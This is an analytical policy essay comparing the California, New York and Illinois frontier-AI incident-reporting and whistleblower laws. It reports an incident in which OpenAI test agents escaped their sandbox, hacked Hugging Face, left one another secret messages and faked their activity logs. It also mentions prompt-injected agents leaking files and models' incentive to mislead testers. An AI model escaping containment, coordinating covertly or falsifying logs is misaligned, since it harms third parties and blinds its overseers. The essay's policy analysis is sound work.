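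LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows that the bill had existed since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech". Senators filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11, 2026, and both houses had passed the bill by May 29, less than three weeks later. The Senate voted 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, so giving the attorney general the reports did not make the bill hard to pass.

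IEMA-OHS administers the reporting channel, issues guidance and prepares the annual reports, and must consult the attorney general on all three. A duty to consult ordinarily means the agency must ask for the attorney general's views but can decide against them. Consultation still gives the attorney general a chance to influence the system before the first report arrives. For example, investigators might ask to include a question about who in the company knew of the problem, while emergency planners would be more interested in whether the danger was continuing.

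Illinois's attorney general depends much less on the agency's judgment than California's or New York's. IEMA-OHS may have the final say on the form, but it cannot decide that a report doesn't merit the attorney general's attention. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large developers, a requirement California's legislators dropped from SB 53. Investigators may therefore be able to compare a company's account of an incident with an auditor's view of its safety practices.

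Because the two offices share the duty, each may assume that the other is dealing with a report. Both must review the reports they receive, but that requirement does not settle which office calls the company first. IEMA-OHS has the power to issue guidance and could use it to assign that task before January.

### The three procedures compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
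|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
| How the attorney general gets a developer's report | If Cal OES forwards it | If DIGIT forwards it, which DIGIT must consider | Directly from the developer |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
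| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the freedom of information law, including forwarded copies | Specified information exempt from the freedom of information law |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

An example with dates shows the differences most easily. Suppose a developer's engineers find strong evidence of a reportable incident on the morning of Monday, April 5, 2027, and confirm it on April 15. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour rule does not apply.

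New York and Illinois require the report by the morning of April 8, a week before the engineers confirm the incident. California requires it by April 20 if the company "discovered" the incident when it found the strong evidence, or by April 30 if it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it. A company that has already written a report for two states would have little reason to delay sending one to the third, but SB 53 would allow it to.

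The Illinois attorney general would have the report on April 8. New York's would get it only if DIGIT forwarded it, which could happen the same day or not at all. California's might learn of the incident only if Cal OES shared the report, an employee came forward, or the company disclosed the incident publicly.

Reports could also bypass a state. California and New York both allow the receiving office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. A developer that chose this option in New York would still have to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report. California has no such requirement, so a developer that chose it there could stop reporting to Cal OES, which would then have no reports from that developer to share with the attorney general.

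### What happened to the bills that named the attorney general

At least four bills between 2024 and 2026 would have made an attorney general the only office to receive developers' incident reports, but none became law in that form. They were California's SB 1047, the July 2025 draft of California's SB 53, and two Illinois bills, House Bill 4799 and the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 instead of those two bills.

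The enacted laws are weaker evidence against sending reports to an attorney general than they appear. In the passages of the SB 1047 veto message that the Assembly committee quoted, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards even to basic uses of them. He did not object there to the attorney general receiving incident reports. California moved the reports to Cal OES without stating a reason, and in Illinois the attorney general kept the reports but had to share them.

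## What counts as a reportable safety incident?

Almost everything in the state laws depends on whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If it doesn't, the developer does not have to report it to the state, and the 24-hour rule for emergencies does not apply. The developer decides this first, and usually alone, because the office that receives reports rarely has another way to learn of the event.

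### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
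- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

The clause on weights covers both outside thieves and dishonest employees. Weights matter because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Copying them does not itself injure anyone, so a theft becomes reportable only once it leads to an injury. Suppose a thief copies a model in January and uses it in June to sabotage a factory, injuring a worker. SB 53 requires no report in January, when the authorities would have the best chance of limiting the damage. The 15-day reporting period starts in June at the earliest.

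The clause on catastrophic harm relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. On the natural reading, harm is reportable under this clause only if a disaster of that size has happened. A broader reading would include smaller harms from a danger that could have grown that large, such as an engineered pathogen that made five people ill before doctors contained it. The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" gives this reading some support. But the law defines the risk by its size, so a developer could reasonably argue that the risk never materialized.

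A loss of control is reportable at a much lower level of harm, such as one worker's broken wrist. But the law doesn't define "loss of control". The term clearly covers a model that ignores a command to stop the robots it is running and injures someone. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that does what a user asked, but in a way nobody expected.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that a rule like this determines whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

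The deception clause is narrow. The model must deceive its own developer, so tricking a customer or another company doesn't count. A model that openly refused to shut down wouldn't qualify either. The episode must also demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify what the developer should compare the risk with. A developer could use its own earlier estimate for the same model or the risk from its previous models, and may reach a different conclusion about whether risk increased depending on which it uses.

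The exception for evaluations makes sense because developers set up tests in which a model has a reason and an opportunity to deceive them, and deception is one of the results these tests are meant to detect. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and it appears only in the deception clause. If a model got out of control and injured someone during a test, the developer would still have to report it.

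### What the later qualifiers removed

The July 2025 draft covered the same four kinds of incident with fewer conditions, as well as the first crossing of a capability threshold. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed that month compares with the enacted law as follows:

| Event | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
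| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Same exception, and reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

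The injury requirement was a late addition, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the bill, attributes to "the new amendments". The requirement changed the clause on weights the most. Under the earlier draft, the developer in the factory example would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it in January, and the attorney general could have passed the report to federal agencies months before anyone used the stolen model.

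The change to the loss-of-control provision removed a large class of reportable events, because software out of control is more likely to damage data and computer systems than to injure people. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped a hospital's billing records, the incident would have been reportable under the draft, but under the enacted law it is reportable only if the damage exceeds $1 billion or someone is hurt as a result.

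The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed in two less obvious ways. The draft covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the draft would have covered the harm, but the enacted law probably wouldn't. The draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law requires a single incident. The lower casualty figure is the only change in the table that widened the definition.

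In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed limiting reportable incidents to "those that actually result in harm" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

Legislators had reasonable grounds for some narrowing. Read literally, the draft would have required a report when an engineer opened a file of weights without the right permission. Because it set no minimum for property damage, it might have covered an AI coding assistant that ignored an instruction and deleted a customer's files. A model that faked a result to finish a programming task might have counted as deceiving its developer. Few of these reports would have helped anyone. But legislators could have excluded them by setting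 a minimum loss, or by requiring that the weights leave the company. The injury requirement also excluded serious thefts.

### Evidence of risk in SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill

SB 1047 and an early version of New York's RAISE Act both counted an event as a reportable safety incident if it showed that a disaster had become more likely, even if no one had been hurt.

The early RAISE text published by the New York State Senate listed much the same events as SB 1047. But it covered any unauthorized use of a frontier model, whereas SB 1047 covered unauthorized use only to cause or enable a critical harm. Under both bills, a listed event was reportable only if it also met the test of increased risk.

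Under SB 1047, the incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, while the early text of New York's RAISE bill required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". The RAISE wording is better suited to discoveries of existing dangers. Suppose a developer finds that a model has been bypassing its monitors for months without doing any damage. The latest bypass may not have increased the risk, but it is good evidence of a danger that nobody had noticed.

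The potential harm still had to be very large. The early RAISE text set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The version of SB 1047 on the California Legislature's record set it at "mass casualties", which it did not define, or $500 million in damage, and also included other grave harms of comparable severity. Both texts were concerned with harm that might follow, whereas SB 53's clause on catastrophic harm covers only harm that has already happened.

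An injury requirement is easier to apply because it asks only whether someone was hurt. Two honest developers could disagree about whether the same failed safeguard increased the risk of mass casualties, and the less cautious one would report less. SB 53's deception clause has the same weakness, since it also depends on the developer's judgment of risk.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The amended New York act and the Illinois act copy California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the core requirements of all three laws as substantially the same. As a result, none of the three states requires a developer to report a theft of weights that has not injured anyone.

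The differences are in the surrounding rules. The reasonable-belief deadlines in New York and Illinois could matter when model weights are stolen, because the link between the theft and a later injury may stay uncertain for months.

New York's amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California and Illinois encourage, but don't require, developers to report similar incidents involving less powerful foundation models. New York's act has no such provision.

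New York and Illinois also made it easier to revisit the definition. DIGIT must include any changes it recommends to the act in its yearly reports, which start in 2028. The Illinois act, as posted on the Illinois General Assembly's website, requires the same of IEMA-OHS from 2029. In California, Cal OES only has to summarize the incidents it has reviewed. If the definition is so narrow that nobody files a report, the summary will be empty, and Cal OES won't have to explain why.

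### The break-in at Hugging Face

The definition had its first major test in the summer of 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they reasoned that the company might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

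OpenAI published its account on July 21, according to a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published more details in an independent report in late August. Pho (2026) summarizes the findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

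Two Assembly committees discussed the incident at a joint hearing on August 10. They had scheduled the hearing before the news broke, as Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the cybersecurity committee, said near the start of CalMatters' transcript. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), listed Anthropic and OpenAI on the first panel and Cal OES on the second.

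Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was well known that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

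### The incident under SB 53

Three of the law's four clauses clearly do not apply. The clause on weights does not apply because neither KQED nor Mission Local reports a theft of OpenAI's weights or an injury. The models' conduct fits the kind described in the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI also lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the clause on loss of control requires a death or bodily injury.

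It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Agents that falsify their logs and leave secret messages seem to use deception in a way that could subvert monitoring. OpenAI might answer that the agents faked the logs to do better on the test, not to hide from their developer. The clause covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that purpose matters, and the purpose of a model's behavior is hard to establish.

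The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI. KQED says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local says the reporting requirements cover incidents outside an evaluation. Both describe the exception more broadly than the law's text does. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive the company. OpenAI could still argue that testing hacking with the safeguards off encourages a model to get around any controls it encounters, including the developer's own.

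Its stronger argument would be that the episode did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The damage was limited, and the test had switched off safeguards that are present in the models customers use. But hundreds of agents had broken into a real company without anyone asking them to, and a similar group might have reached a hospital or a power company. That looks like evidence of increased risk, and the law doesn't require the evidence to be conclusive.

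Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but not obvious. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His not knowing would not have excused the developer, whose duty depends on what it discovers itself. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the threshold to Mission Local, but the reply was about cybersecurity incidents in general and did not address deception.

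### The incident under the July 2025 draft and SB 1047

Under the July 2025 draft, the attorney general would probably have received a report. The clauses on weights and catastrophic harm would not have applied, for much the same reasons as under the enacted law. But loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", and the draft set no minimum. The models had entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and Hugging Face had to find and shut down the intrusion. A lawyer could argue that this was an expense and not damage to property, especially as it was unclear in July whether any customer data had been taken. The faked logs might also have been reportable under the deception clause, which had the same exception for evaluations but did not require any increase in catastrophic risk.

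SB 1047 had no exception for evaluations in its definition of an incident. Going through its four clauses:

- The models acted on their own, other than at a user's request. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only within the test.
- The clause on the theft or escape of weights does not seem to apply, because the models attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's systems and there is no report that their weights left the company.
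- The isolated environment failed to hold them, which was a critical failure of a technical control.
- The clause on unauthorized use to cause or enable a critical harm does not apply, because no harm on that scale occurred.

Two clauses fit the incident, so the outcome would have depended on whether it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill's examples of critical harm included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from an AI model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The agents arguably raised the chance of such harm while they were loose on the internet. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were looking for test answers and posed little danger of that kind.

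Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several triggers for a report. He wrote both SB 1047 and the enacted law and was running for Congress at the time, so he is not neutral, but the bill's text supports his view well. In July he had defended the enacted law to KQED as strong but said the work was not finished.

If OpenAI discovered the incident by July 21, when it published its account, a report would have been due by July 24 under SB 1047 and by August 5 under the July 2025 draft, both before the hearing. The report might have come much earlier, since Mission Local says OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

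Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to CalMatters' transcript. It found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models got into real organizations' systems while treating them as part of the exercise.

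This is hard to call deception, since the models apparently did what their testers had asked, but in the wrong place. It is also unclear whether Anthropic lost control of them. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require a report. The July 2025 draft might have required one, depending on whether the break-ins damaged anyone's property. SB 1047 might have covered the break-ins as a failure of technical controls, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

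### Should near misses count?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18, 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, also wants these laws to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 already applies at those stages if someone is hurt, so requiring reports when nobody is hurt would be the larger change.

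The brief's main evidence is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI developers that chose to disclose them. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn of the incidents through those laws. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union and told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, but California's reporting law did not require it to tell the state anything.

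Voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to know how common these events are. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had avoided them. By September, Meta had also publicized incidents, according to Mission Local. Companies have a reason to stay silent, because disclosing failures attracts criticism that silent competitors avoid.

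I find the argument from luck more persuasive still.

Whether an escaped model injures anyone depends partly on whose systems it happens to reach. The same failure at OpenAI could have let the model into a hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's, and engineers would have had the same flaw to fix. Under an injury requirement, the state would learn of the flaw only if someone were injured.

Sidhu and colleagues observe that other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. The paper lists finding new risks and checking whether safeguards work among the uses of incident reports. A near miss can be as informative as an accident for both purposes.

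The wording of the law supports a narrow trigger. The Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report all of their cybersecurity incidents, which is a fair description of the statute. AI companies face phishing emails and stolen passwords like any other business, and a state office would learn little about frontier models from reports of each one. Too many reports could also bury the important ones, as the California Report warned.

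It is also hard to say where a near miss begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with how to count repeated failures. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700, and Anthropic's three cases could count as one testing mistake or three. Under a law that penalizes each violation, a higher count could mean larger penalties.

A broad duty might also discourage developers from looking for problems if each discovery creates a legal duty and a possible investigation. Anthropic found its three cases because it went back through its logs. To address this concern, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors, rules that limit how the authorities may use a report against the company that filed it.

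The Cal OES reply doesn't really answer GovAI, which has not proposed that companies report every cybersecurity incident. A law could cover fewer incidents than that without requiring bodily injury. For example, it could cover any event in which a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems. That would include the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but exclude an ordinary phishing attack on either company. It would also exclude a model caught one step earlier, inside its developer's own network, so legislators would still have to decide how close a near miss must come to be reportable.

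A wider definition would not be enough by itself. According to Mission Local, the METR and Redwood investigators covered only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A report on the state's four-item form would have contained far less than they published. GovAI therefore combines near-miss reporting with independent investigations of more serious cases and rules requiring developers to preserve certain data.

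### Proposals to change California's threshold

Governor Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", Mission Local reports. Updating the definition of an incident would take a new bill, because neither the Department of Technology's yearly review nor Cal OES's power to issue regulations covers that definition.

Support for a stronger law has grown since the summer. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for a stronger SB 53. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that legislators questioned AI executives and experts again in October.

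On December 7, 2026, legislators introduced a package of AI bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists the package's aims as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, but not a new threshold for incident reports. On the same day, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) names two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. Both also sponsored SB 53, Encode under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Legislators could use either the package or the ASSURE Act to widen the definition of a reportable incident, but until they pass such a change, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could again go unreported to the state.

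## Who may report, and who is protected for reporting?

Only frontier developers have to report incidents, so if a developer decides that an event does not qualify, the state may learn of it only from someone else. In all three states, any member of the public or an employee could report it, and the employee would have some protection from retaliation.

### Reports from the public

The laws don't define "member of the public", so the term presumably covers ordinary users, university researchers, companies that use a model, and businesses that an AI agent has attacked.

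People outside the developer usually see what a model did but not why. For example, a chatbot user who received instructions for making a pathogen has the transcript but can't tell whether other users got the same answer. The form also includes a question about whether the incident arose from internal use of the model, which outsiders can rarely answer.

An office that receives a report from a member of the public doesn't have to read it. The three acts also give the person who filed it no right to a reply and no protection if the company sues them. The exemption from public records requests keeps the person's name from the company and journalists, but it also prevents outsiders from using such a request to check whether the office followed up.

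### Which employees SB 53 protects

Employees know far more than the public, and they can report directly to California's attorney general. California law gives the widest protection to covered employees, whose job is "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or fix the problem, or use a contract or policy to prevent them from doing so.

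It is unclear how many people this covers. The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that damages only property and also applies to a frontier developer's smaller foundation models. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security could therefore be a covered employee. On a narrow reading, only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk would be covered. A court may have to decide, so employees may not know whether they are protected before they report.

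A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

An employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law and nobody has been hurt. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face, but a covered OpenAI employee could still have reported it to the attorney general, with protection, if there was reasonable cause to believe that the escaped agents posed a catastrophic danger. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to meet this condition, and worries that people will stay silent because such harm is so hard to estimate.

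Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. A programmer at OpenAI who saw the same evidence would have needed reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, for example by failing to report deception that met the definition. Since incident reports are confidential, the programmer might not know whether the company had filed one. LawAI suggests this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

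SB 53 does not list Cal OES among the recipients to whom covered employees can make protected reports. The general law protects an employee who reports a violation to Cal OES, but one who reports a danger that involves no violation could lose protection. Employees could easily make this mistake because companies send their own reports to Cal OES. SB 53 also does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

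Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". The law almost certainly means California's attorney general, because it lets employees use that office's hotline and has the office summarize their reports for the state legislature. It is less certain whether a member of Congress counts.

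### The attorney general's hotline

The hotline is older than SB 53 and serves every industry. The California Department of Industrial Relations prints the hotline's number on the official notice about whistleblowers' rights. California's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the attorney general to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation".

For frontier AI, it is not obvious which authority that is. If a caller describes a violation of SB 53, the attorney general can keep the case, because only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties. If the caller describes a danger that breaks no law, Cal OES could study it. But LawAI finds that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene.

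During the initial review of a hotline call, the attorney general and any agency that receives the referral must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI also criticizes the reporting channels outside the company for having no confidentiality requirement, but this is wrong about the hotline.

This rule is weak because it covers only the initial review, and the section does not specify when that review ends. SB 53 also allows the attorney general to forward covered employees' reports to the same recipients as incident reports. The office must consider certain risks before forwarding a report, but exposing the employee's identity is not one of them. A careful office would remove the name anyway, but on a small safety team the details alone could identify the employee.

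Employees also have to believe that someone will understand what they report. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the group that ran the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the figure is only suggestive. According to the article, the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

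### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to contact employees without knowing their names. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

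The quarterly rule is probably the most useful part because it makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning. Anonymity is less secure. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify who wrote a report, especially if few people have access to the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a vague suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

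An employee who has a claim is in a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. The state's own penalty is weak. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident.

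### Contractors and independent testers

The July 2025 draft protected more people. It covered contractors as well as employees, and did not limit protection to staff with safety duties, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It also would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside organizations that help them assess catastrophic risk, or those organizations' employees, from giving information to the attorney general.

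By September legislators had dropped these protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Excluding contractors matters more in AI than in most industries because developers often hire them to test models, for example by attacking the models to find weaknesses. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

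Independent testers may be the best-informed outsiders. They can see a model before its release, and they have less reason than the developer to play down what they find. A tester may report through the public channel, but Ganz and Koch warn that a nondisclosure agreement can forbid it, and SB 53 does not override such an agreement. The developer can also stop hiring a tester who reports.

Starting in 2028, Illinois law requires that independent auditors have access to the unredacted versions of documents that large developers publish. An auditor gives its findings to the developer, which then sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and IEMA-OHS. The act does not give the auditor a separate way to warn either office.

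### The attorney general's annual summary

From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed. The office must anonymize and combine the information, as Cal OES must with information about incidents, and must also protect employees' confidentiality.

The attorney general's report will cover only disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed, and SB 53 doesn't require the office to review them. A warning from a contractor or a programmer outside the safety team does not have to appear. The first reports may contain little more than a count of disclosures, to avoid revealing who made them, but legislators could still learn from the count whether anyone is using the channel.

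### New York and Illinois

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text that replaced the original RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. According to MultiState, the bill had one when introduced, but lawmakers removed it in an amendment. Employees must instead rely on the state's general law, New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*.

That law is better than SB 53 because it protects former employees and individual independent contractors, and covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without a minimum number of deaths. Its main drawback is that employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the company would destroy evidence or that the supervisor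 already knows and won't act. An employee in a hurry has to judge whether an exception applies, and may have to defend that judgment in court.

New York's law probably gives little protection to the staff of an outside testing firm who report a developer. It covers people who disclose their own employer's conduct, and the developer is the testing firm's client.

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's employee provisions but added IEMA-OHS to the list of recipients for protected reports, whereas California's SB 53 does not list Cal OES. Covered employees in Illinois can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The same act amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The Whistleblower Act already protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial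 and specific danger, so employees outside the safety team have more protection in Illinois than in California.

The Illinois law appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about how the act relates to other laws. A court might well correct the error, but until one does or legislators fix it, employees can't be sure the exemption covers their reports.

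| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Covered employees under the AI law; any employee under the general law |
| How serious the danger must be | Catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Catastrophic risk under the AI law; substantial and specific danger under the general law |
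| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause under the AI law; good faith under the general law |
| Must the employee tell the company first? | No | Usually, before going to a public body | No |
| Attorney general's hotline named in the AI law | Whistleblower hotline | None | Workplace Rights Hotline |
| Required yearly summary of employees' reports | Yes, by the attorney general | No | No |

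### Victims, business users and researchers

A victim may notice an incident before the developer does, but often can't tell whose model was responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face could have given a state office the date and a good description of the attack, but it could not have said whether a frontier model was involved or whether the developer was using it internally.

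A business that builds a service on someone else's model knows what it asked the model to do, which tools it provided and what went wrong for its customers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, including the developer's training and design choices and conditions outside the model. The business can usually describe those conditions, but it needs the developer to explain the other causes. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending out private files, the business may have the page and a list of the files, while the developer may hold the records that show why the agent followed the instructions.

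Academic researchers often find dangers before any incident happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads on its own between computers. On the state forms, the person reporting gives the date of an incident and the reasons it qualifies, so a laboratory demonstration does not fit. Models that can run locally may also fall below the computing threshold, in which case the reporting laws would not cover even a real attack using them.

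### Reporting beyond frontier developers

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, uses the Toronto worm as one of its main examples in arguing for wider reporting. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarize a memo they wrote in response to New York's law. They argue that a threshold based on computing power misses much of the danger from AI agents, which depends on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of those downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of that half could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

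The argument is stronger for open models, because their developers often can't see what other people do with them. If only the developer has a duty to report, even a conscientious one won't report incidents it can't see. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would include businesses that use models.

The counterargument is that reports from so many sources would be unreliable. A victim may blame the wrong model, a business may mistake its own faulty setup for a model failure, and a competitor may exaggerate. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, also warns that people often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and emergency response, and that the resulting systems can be "too broad to be actionable". A single channel that took attacks, research findings and general complaints would run that risk.

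Matias and Zhang accept part of this objection. They write that transparency efforts will be unreliable until standards exist for reporting and analyzing incidents, and they want strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Developers could be misled too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of their activity logs, so a company that relied on those logs could have filed an inaccurate report in good faith.

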